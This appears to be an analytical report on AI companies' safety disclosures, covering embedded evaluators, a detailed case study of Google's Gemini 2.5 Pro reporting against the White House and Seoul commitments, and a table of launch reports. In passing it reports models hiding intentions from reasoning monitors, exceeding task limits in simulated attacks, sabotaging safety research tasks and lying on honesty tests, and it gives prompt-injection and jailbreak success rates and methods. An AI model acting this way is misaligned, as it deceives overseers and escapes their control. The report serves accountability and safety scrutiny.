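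No standard of this kind can make up for weak science. An independent tester is less likely to hide a bad result, but can still miss a danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems under control, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results are informative outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as researchers move from testing one model to testing several that work together.

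### The embedded evaluators pledged in September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. A dispute soon arose over what the evaluators could publish. Both companies had sought significant control over this because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

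Anthropic was the first to give this access, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive it. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models).

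The terms differ a good deal. The table's details of Anthropic's arrangements come from Reuters. Its details of OpenAI's arrangements come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
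|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. | No approval needed. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can question them in public. |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of one chapter of the August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve it |
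| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their written reasoning | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

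On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first assessment under the new Anthropic arrangement. METR states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

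Readers of that assessment benefit from knowing that someone without Anthropic's commercial interest has seen the evidence, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusion. This matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have read it differently. By contrast, METR reported in its spring pilot that, except where it noted otherwise, the four companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

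OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. It also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

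Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the evaluators credible, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right. The programme is still worth having, because Apollo will look for signs that models tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use, which readers of a launch report cannot do.

To find out whether a company follows its own policy, evaluators need its employees to be candid. Under Apollo's terms, it can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Staff who fear for their jobs will also tell evaluators less. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators,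 which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Commercial ties are another concern. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and also runs a joint business group with it. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture's findings deserve less weight than METR's. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it may improve the models without giving the public much of a check.

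Access is also of limited use without enough time. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days in total at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

Embedded evaluators may not make information available sooner either. In September, OpenAI set out principles for assessors, one of which is that companies should have time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But if the problem is a reason not to release a model, and the company releases it anyway, users may not hear about it until they have relied on the model for weeks.

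## A case worked through: Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it 22 days later. Google had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, so the case tests the terms of each. All day numbers count from 25 March.

### The first 22 days

Kavukcuoglu announced the model as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" and wrote that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". Anyone could use it in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out models, and paying subscribers could select it in the Gemini app. Google had not yet set a price for heavier use. Transformer pointed out that the announcement did not contain the word "safety" and called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". Within days Google gave the app's free users access too, saying in a post quoted by TIME that it wanted to get the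 model "into more people's hands asap".

On 2 April, day 8, Google first commented on the missing report. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had run "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. Assurance evaluations are tests by Google staff outside the team that built the model. On day 9, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the release was experimental.

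Nolan and Kahn published their article on 9 April, day 15, when Google had still not published a card. They had also asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had tested the model. Google did not answer, although it had given the UK institute earlier Gemini models. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later.

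Google's card came out on 16 April. It has a cover and seven numbered pages, though reporters counted six or eight. Google listed "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations" among its types of test, but gave no results from them and mentioned no external evaluators. The only safety figures are five automated measures, such as how often the model broke Google's content rules and whether its refusals sounded polite, each compared with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main safety limitations Google named were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy". Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and a technical report after general availability.

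### The criticism, and Google's denial

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the card "meager" and said it told "a troubling story of a race to the bottom". Kahn and Nolan reported his comments on 17 April, along with Google's statement that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". Google did not identify a mistake in the critics' account.

Bankston suggested that Google was holding back results until it released the model to all users. That is hard to reconcile with TIME's account that Google had already given the model to its free users by early April. He also suspected that Google hadn't finished its safety testing when the card came out, which remains possible. Google published its dangerous-capability results 12 days later, which suggests that the tests were at least well advanced when the card came out, but doesn't show when Google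 ran them.

Dataconomy reported that Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project and Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy were also disappointed by how little the card contained. The edition dated 16 April names Google's safety framework, although Dataconomy wrote that the card did not mention it at all. But readers learn only that Google had a set of tests, not the results.

### The dangerous-capability results, day 34

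Google replaced the card with a 17-page version on 28 April. The details here come from the 9 May edition, which keeps the March model's results, with some scores corrected, and adds a few results for an updated model.

The expanded card gives a definition and a conclusion for each of seven critical capability levels, the thresholds in Google's safety framework. Google concluded that the model had not reached any of them:

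| Risk area | Main results for the March model | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | More detailed and accurate answers than earlier models, but no consistent help through the hardest steps | Threshold not reached |
| Cyberattacks | In one set of hacking challenges, it solved 75 of 76 easy ones, 10 of 13 medium and 1 of 13 hard | Neither threshold reached, but alarm triggered for one |
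| AI research | An average score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks | Neither threshold reached |
| Deceptive behaviour | It solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 on awareness of its own situation | Neither threshold reached |

The most important finding is that the model set off the alarm for the cyberattack threshold, which a model reaches if it could cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less. Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach that threshold, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards. The public learned this on day 34 of access to the model. Google didn't publish the score that triggers the alarm, so outsiders can't tell how far past it the model went.

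Google's conclusion about AI research is less firm than its summary table suggests. One of the two thresholds is for a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. The table lists it as "not reached", but in the text Google wrote "Likely no" and admitted that it had no dedicated test. It relied on the model's poor typical results on RE-Bench. It put average performance at 10–30% of a human expert's, but did not explain how that fits with the score of 0.73, which it had recalculated for the May edition.

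Google's own experts put open-ended questions to the model about biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but not chemical ones. "Third party external testers", whom Google did not name, included chemistry in their work, but Google published none of their results. For chemical weapons, the public therefore has only multiple-choice scores and Google's overall conclusion.

It is also unclear whether Google ran these evaluations before it released the model. The spokesperson's statement of 2 April did not mention them. The first card listed them among the types of test Google had held "prior to release". The expanded version dropped those words and said that tests of Gemini 2.0, the previous generation, had given Google confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a threshold. Google may therefore have relied on the older model's results when it released the new one. That would fit its policy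 of testing at intervals, but the new model then triggered an alarm, and a developer should learn that before hundreds of millions of people have access. Neither version of the card gives the dates of the tests, which would settle the question.

### General availability, day 84

Google declared the model generally available on 17 June 2025 in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* (Doshi, 2025), which linked to the technical report. The report has the same date on its first page, so Google kept its promise about this document by publishing it on the day of general availability. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, dated this report less exactly, to late June, "months after the full version was released".

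In the introduction to a later edition of the technical report, reprinted with a Chinese translation as *gemini v2.5技术报告英中对照版* (2025), Google repeated that the model had reached no critical capability level in any area. The report's most useful additions are on subjects that the April and May cards covered little or not at all.

One is red teaming. Google used other Gemini models to attack the new one automatically, and reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro broke its rules on dangerous content at a rate of 24.3%, down from 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google also tested whether instructions hidden in an email could get the model to send out a user's private information. The three attack methods succeeded in 31% to 64% of the test scenarios. These rates were lower than the older model's, but a company planning to connect Gemini to its staff's email would have wanted them in March.

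Another is bias. Google found that its models tended to make more unfounded inferences about lighter-skinned people in images. The earlier cards contain nothing on the subject.

### The three documents compared

| | Card of 16 April (day 22) | Expanded card of 28 April (day 34) | Technical report of 17 June (day 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | A type of test in a list, with no results | Results in four risk areas | No critical capability level reached |
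| Safety framework | Named once | Seven thresholds, each with a definition and a conclusion | Purpose and risk areas explained |
| External evaluators | No mention | Mentioned but not named | Still not named, according to PauseAI |
| Red teaming | Methods only | Methods only | Results of automated attacks |
| Bias | No mention | No mention | Results on inferences about people in images |

Google therefore published what it had promised under commitment six in stages. The model's limitations and a few safety scores came out on day 22, the dangerous-capability results on day 34, and the red-teaming results and the discussion of bias on day 84. Most of what Google had agreed to publish came later than the 22 days that critics usually cite.

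The figures that appear in all three documents are hard to compare. In the first card, Google reported that the model's text answers broke its content rules 3.6% less often than those of Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the May edition the improvement for the same model was 7.0%, and in June, for Gemini 2.5 Pro as finally released, it was 0.9%. For questions about images, Google reported a 4.2% improvement, then a 0.8% improvement, then a 1.8% deterioration. Google explained that it had improved the tests, so the results were not comparable, and that it had reviewed the June violations and found none that were egregious. This explanation is reasonable, but neither card gives the underlying violation rates, so a reader can't tell whether any of these changes matter.

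### The lawmakers' letter, day 157

On 29 August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by PauseAI UK. The letter's web page now lists 63 signatories. They include a former defence secretary, Des Browne, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies' conduct, but had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London.

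The letter's main charge concerns paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, under which companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments help to assess their models. PauseAI UK also quoted the promises to assess risks "before deploying" a model, with input from independent evaluators "as appropriate", and to provide "public transparency". The signatories asked Google for three things:

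- a definition of deployment that includes any model the public can use
- a timeline for publishing safety reports on all future models
- the names of the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their tests

Some of the letter is imprecise. The signatories wrote that only a minimal card had appeared "a month later", but that card came after three weeks, and by the end of the fifth week Google had replaced it with one containing pages of results. The letter does not mention those results, which had been public for four months. Its complaint about external evaluators is much stronger. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* records that none of the reports Google published up to June named the outside testers or stated whether any government had been involved.

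Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. Its spokesperson told TIME that "as part of our development process" its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Five months after the launch, Google also publicly named three of the other testers for the first time: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

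TIME then reported that Google had given the model to the UK institute only after releasing it on 25 March, a detail missing from that statement. The institute's findings may have helped Google improve the model before general availability, so it is fair to count them as part of development, but they cannot have informed the decision to release the model to the public in March.

Late access for the UK institute did not violate the wording of the Seoul commitments, though, because the companies never promised that a government would test every model before release. Also, Google's home government under those terms is the United States, not the UK. Nolan and Kahn had asked about both countries' institutes in April, but Google's answer in August covered only the British one.

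### The verdict, clause by clause

The three rows on timing use the three readings of the deadline set out earlier.

| Clause | What is established | What is disputed | What remains unknown | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House: coverage | The model was new, open to the public and, by Google's account, ahead of its rivals | Whether an "experimental" release counts | Nothing that would change the answer | Covered |
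| White House: report due at first public access | The first card came on day 22, dangerous-capability results on day 34, red teaming and bias on day 84 | Whether the pledge set this deadline | Nothing that would change the answer | Late |
| White House: report due at general availability | All four contents were public by 17 June | Whether a developer may set its own deadline | Nothing that would change the answer | On time |
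| White House: report due within a reasonable time | Google had some test results before the launch | How long is reasonable | When Google ran the dangerous-capability evaluations, and why it waited to publish | Probably kept for dangerous capabilities, doubtful for red teaming and bias |
| White House: contents | Google eventually covered all four items | Whether it gave enough detail | What the external testers found | Kept in form by day 84 |
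| Seoul: disclosure of results | Google published results on day 34, and the pledge has no deadline | Whether the pledge requires a report on each model | Whether Google finished its risk assessment before the launch | Probably kept, but late |
| Seoul: government involvement | Google did not answer in April, and confirmed the UK institute's role in August | Whether a mention of unnamed testers was enough | Any role of the US institute, and the date and results of the UK tests | Broken until August, and only partly kept since |

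Coverage is the easiest clause to judge. Google's benchmark table in the April card shows Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead on seven of the ten tests with rivals' scores, counting only single attempts. It trailed on two coding tests and one test of factual accuracy. A determined critic could argue that these results don't make it "overall more powerful", but Google's public defence was that the model was experimental.

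Google's best argument on timing is that the pledge has no date and that Google published everything by general availability. Its conduct makes this less persuasive. The safety scores in the first card come from one of the kinds of test that Google said it had run before the release, so it could have published them at launch with a note that more would follow. Instead, it told reporters that it hadn't published because the model was labelled experimental, which had nothing to do with whether the results were ready.

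Google's clearest breach was not disclosing whether governments were involved in testing. In Google's defence, paragraph VIII has no deadline and doesn't require a company to name its testers, and Google did disclose in April that it had used outside testers. But the paragraph's first example of outsiders is governments, and a company can state in one sentence whether a government has tested its model. When reporters asked, Google declined to say. It still had not said in June, when it declared the model finished and published its fullest report, so it was in breach even on the most lenient reading of the deadline. PauseAI was right to treat this as a breach of the commitment's wording and the late report as a breach of its spirit.

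Google could still resolve most of the unknowns by publishing the dates when it ran each evaluation and gave each outsider access. The UK institute could also publish the dates for its own tests, which would be better evidence than Google's account of them.

### What Google changed afterwards

Google handled its next advanced release differently. In May 2025 it showed Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not release it widely. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google said it was "taking extra time" for more frontier safety evaluations because the mode was "defining the frontier". Google's card for Deep Think is dated 1 August, four weeks before the lawmakers' letter, so the letter can't have caused the change. The criticism in April may have, though Google didn't say so.

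Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) states that it has "more essential information" than earlier cards, and gives training data, distribution and intended uses as examples, but not safety tests. Google also issued a new version of its safety framework on 22 September, 24 days after the letter. On its page about the framework, Google DeepMind promises to involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company about as much discretion as it had in Seoul.

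Google's replies to the letter did not include the definition of deployment or the timeline for future reports that the lawmakers had requested. In response to their third request, Google gave some names for this one model but no dates.

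## What developers published with their launches in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Google took 22 days after launch to publish its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI took 42 days to publish one on Grok 4, and OpenAI published none on GPT-4.1. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were publishing long reports on launch day or close to it.

The table covers fourteen launches. "W" after a developer's name means it signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and "S" means it signed the Seoul commitments. All five developers in the table also signed the Accord of September 2026, which contains no promise to publish. The reporting delay starts on the first day anyone could use the model, free or paid. A dash means there is no reliable figure or name.

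| Model and developer | First public access | First safety report | Reporting delay | Length | Dangerous-capability results as numbers | External evaluators named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, OpenAI (W, S) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | — | Yes | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google (W, S) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | 7 pages | Not until day 34 | None |
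| Llama 4, Meta (W, S) | 5 April 2025 | 5 April 2025 | None | Part of a model card | No | None |
| GPT-4.1, OpenAI (W, S) | 14 April 2025 | None | No report | — | No | None |
| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (W, S) | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | None | 124 pages | Yes | Apollo Research and others |
| Grok 4, xAI (S) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | — | Yes | — |
| ChatGPT agent, OpenAI (W, S) | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | None | — | Yes | SecureBio, UK AI Security Institute |
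| Deep Think update, Google (W, S) | 12 February 2026 | None of its own at launch | 7 days until the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro | — | No | None |
| Muse Spark, Meta (W, S) | 8 April 2026 | By 3 June 2026 | 56 days at most | — | Yes | — |
| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (W, S) | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | None | 319 pages | Yes | UK AI Security Institute |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic (W, S) | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | None | Over 200 pages | Yes | — |
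| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (W, S) | A few days after 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None | 28,000 words | Yes | SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Google (W, S) | 13 October 2026 | By 13 October 2026 | None for the model card | 14 pages, plus 217 in a second report | Yes | — |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI (W, S) | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | None | — | — | — |

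For some other recent models, the dates are too vague to calculate a delay. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns model reports into trading cards, lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 under September 2026 and DeepSeek V4-Pro under August. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and has published system cards for both.

### Delay and detail since early 2025

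Three of the seven launches from 2025 had reports that came at least three weeks late, and a fourth had no report. Five of the seven from 2026 had one by the first day of public access. The reports also became more detailed. In spring 2025, Google and Meta each published a first report with no dangerous-capability scores. None of the big American developers did this with a flagship model in the 2026 rows.

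Part of this improvement comes from the choice of launches. Most of the 2025 launches are in the table because somebody complained about them, while most of the 2026 ones are there because they were the newest flagship models. The 14 launches are not a random sample, so their average delay would be a poor guide to the industry. Free Systems' index has the opposite bias because it can't include models released without a report. OpenAI and Anthropic also account for 16 of its 28 entries.

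Comparisons within one company are a better guide. OpenAI took 23 days to report on deep research. Five months later, it launched a successor that combined deep research with a tool that operates a web browser, and it published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) the same day. Google went from seven pages on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 231 on Gemini 4 Argon, and Meta went from a few paragraphs on Llama 4 to a full report on Muse Spark. In all three cases, the later report was much more useful.

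The companies may deserve only some of the credit, because over the same period laws on model reports came into force and the models became more dangerous by the companies' own measures, which gave the companies more to explain.

### Five disputed launches

**Deep research.** OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2 February 2025) offered Pro subscribers a tool that searches the web for many minutes and then writes a long report. The tool ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. *We're in Deep Research* complained that the tool launched two days after o3-mini without a system card, and called this strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was sad that the company had not included even a brief discussion of red teaming.

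The card came out on 25 February. OpenAI began extending the tool from its $200-a-month plan to its $20 plan the same day (Willison, 2025). The delay was 23 days according to the dates on OpenAI's own pages, one day longer than in some counts.

The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI had finished "rigorous safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews" before Pro users got access, and then did more testing on select risks before the wider release. The additional testing is a good reason to make the cheaper plan wait. But the earlier testing means that OpenAI already had results on 2 February and could have published them.

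The release was public, though small at $200 a month, and Pro users would have found those results useful. A tool that reads web pages can pick up instructions that an attacker has hidden there, which is called prompt injection. In one of OpenAI's tests with images, prompt injection worked 18.5% of the time before the company added protections and 2.6% of the time afterwards. External red teamers got past some refusals with simple methods such as role-play, deliberate misspellings and Morse code.

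**GPT-4.1.** OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" is fairly convincing, since the company's own reasoning models were stronger and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been out for three weeks. The model therefore probably fell outside both the White House and Seoul definitions. In May 2025, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a page where it publishes test results between launches. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the hub covers topics such as hallucination rates, harmful content and how easily users can get around a model's safeguards. These results are useful to customers, but they don't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

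**Llama 4.** Meta published its model card for Llama 4 on time, together with the model. In the card's safety section, Meta reported that it had assessed chemical, biological and cyber risks. It concluded that the model did not plausibly enable a catastrophic outcome through cyberattacks, but it gave no scores, so readers could not check that conclusion.

Meta let people download Llama 4, so anyone with the right skills could remove its safeguards. That made what the model could do without them the most important thing to publish. This is true even though Meta could argue that Llama 4 was not a frontier model and so needed no report. Meta compared it with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, not with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model released 11 days earlier.

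**Grok 4.** xAI's only promise to publish model reports was the one it made in Seoul. Elon Musk promoted Grok 4 as the smartest AI in the world, which makes it hard to argue that the Seoul commitments didn't cover it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in July 2025 that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations. xAI didn't publish any results until 20 August, 42 days after launch, so if Hendrycks was right, it had at least some results weeks earlier.

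**The Deep Think update.** Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models spend longer on hard problems. Google released a new version on 12 February 2026. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, covers the release in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance", so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

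A spokesperson first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Both statements could be true, but the second means that Google had newer results and published none of them. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that for that week people were using a frontier model Google hadn't announced.

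That suspicion rests on timing and on the jump in the score, so it could be wrong. But even if Deep Think ran on exactly the same model, Google's first explanation fails, because extra computing power would then have nearly tripled the model's score on a hard test, and the old results would no longer have described what users could do with it.

OpenAI has made a similar argument for its "Pro" models, which also apply more computing power to an existing model. It referred users of o3-pro to the card for o3 because the two share an underlying model. Its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking doesn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro. The argument is reasonable if the developer tested the underlying model with at least as much computing power as the Pro version uses. A developer that makes this argument should publish how the two amounts compare.

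### OpenAI: system cards with change logs

OpenAI collects its reports on its *Deployment safety* website. A new flagship gets a full system card, and smaller related models often get an addendum to an existing card. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, has an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. This avoids repetition, but readers need both documents. OpenAI also published a card for GPT-6 Cyber, which it offers only to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The 2023 pledge covers only public releases, so it didn't require this card.

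OpenAI's 28,000-word card for GPT-6 Astra shows how much the company now discloses. OpenAI published it on 3 September 2026, when a limited group of organisations got the model. ChatGPT subscribers got access a few days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), so the public could, unusually, read the card before using the model. OpenAI also published a short summary, *Safety overview*.

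In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), most dangerous-capability scores come with the score that would have caused concern. For help with known biological threats, OpenAI took these lines from the performance of human experts:

| Test | Line | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
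| Knowledge that comes from hands-on experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct so that refusing to answer doesn't make a model look less capable than it is. In the third row, Astra crosses the line only because refusals are counted this way. Astra crossed the lines on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as "High" risk in biology. OpenAI was less sure of its lines for the next level, "Critical", where it tested skills such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. It called three of those four lines difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra did not cross any of the four lines.

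OpenAI published mixed evidence on Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its own experts had Astra attack a widely used browser with almost no human guidance. The model took 29 hours to find previously unknown flaws and break in, but the experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation and rated the model "Critical".

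The card also includes results unfavorable to OpenAI. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that this works less well with Astra than with its predecessor. In one comparison, Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the older model. A model with that much control over its wording might be able to hide its intentions. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* also points to unfavorable findings from outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model sometimes carried out simulated attacks beyond its task even when testers had spelled out the limits.

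OpenAI added six entries to the card's change log in September. On the 9th it expanded its description of the limitations of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It added that finding no failures in these tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. On the 22nd it corrected Astra's scores on a set of medical questions because it had set up the test incorrectly. It also added appendices on two smaller models and a new agent product.

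OpenAI changed the card for GPT-5.5 even sooner. It published the card on 23 April 2026 and added material on safeguards for software developers the next day, as a comparison of versions at ConductAtlas shows. A change log lets readers tell what the company disclosed on launch day and what it added later.

### Anthropic: very long cards and quick corrections

Anthropic publishes a system card for each major model, and Free Systems lists seven from April to September 2026. It published one for Claude Mythos Preview in April even though it gave only selected organisations access to that model. Like OpenAI, Anthropic records its corrections. One day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, it removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to the new model. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected the model name in several figures.

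These cards contain a lot of evidence, but few people can read them all. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a detailed review of the 319-page card, states that it skips various things because there is too much to cover. It also covers only briefly whatever had not changed since the last few cards.

A serious finding can get lost in a document of that size. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, points to an example. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic published this result, but Simula complains that it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". A first page listing every measure on which the new model is worse than the old one would solve most of this problem.

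### Google, Meta and xAI

Google splits its safety reporting across several documents. For Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, it published a short model card, a separate report on its safety framework and a supplement on methods. Google states in the card that the model reached no critical capability level, but Samadi points out that a reader needs the framework report to see what that means and how Google decided. Google discloses in the supplement that some scores for rival models came from those models' developers. It divided its reporting the same way for Gemini 4 Argon.

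Google also talks more openly about government testing than it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026, it promoted its work with the US government on pre-release testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Google first released Carbon to cybersecurity defenders. It then opened the model only to customers of its most expensive subscription or its paid service for software developers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. This wider release still counts as public, as does the release of deep research on the $200 plan.

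Google's 2025 plan to publish one full report per model family would not be enough for Gemini 4. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists four Gemini 4 models launched in five weeks: Argon on 13 October, then Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon between 10 and 18 November. Google describes Carbon as its most capable reasoning model, and a report on Argon can't show what a stronger model can do.

Meta has changed the most. According to Samadi, its *Safety & Preparedness Report* for Muse Spark sets out the evidence behind the decision to launch and is the most expansive single document of the eight he compares. Meta reported that without safeguards the model had probably reached the company's high-risk category for chemistry and biology. It then described the safeguards it had added and argued that the remaining risk was acceptable for use in its own assistant, Meta AI. The report also includes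 confidence intervals and a change log. Samadi discussed it on 3 June 2026, so Meta published it at most 56 days after launch, and possibly much sooner.

xAI publishes shorter model cards, and one of them revealed an awkward fact about the company. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. As Gallagher recounts, xAI replied that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it can act on its own, as coding models do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%. Outsiders could see the problem only because xAI had published both the rule and the score. Free Systems' index includes Grok 4.6, from August 2026, but not its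 successor, Grok 4.7.

### Chinese developers and Mistral

Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were not on that list and did not sign the White House commitments either, so neither set of commitments applies to them. All three publish documents about their models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have usually released a technical report along with a model that anyone can download. Those reports mainly cover the model's design, training and benchmark scores.

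When a developer lets people download a model, outsiders can partly make up for missing safety results by removing the safeguards and testing the model's dangerous abilities themselves, which is impossible with a closed model. Criminals can also remove the safeguards, without waiting for those tests. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 but, TecAdmin reports, has not released it for download, so the public depends on Alibaba for safety results, just as it depends on OpenAI for results on Astra.

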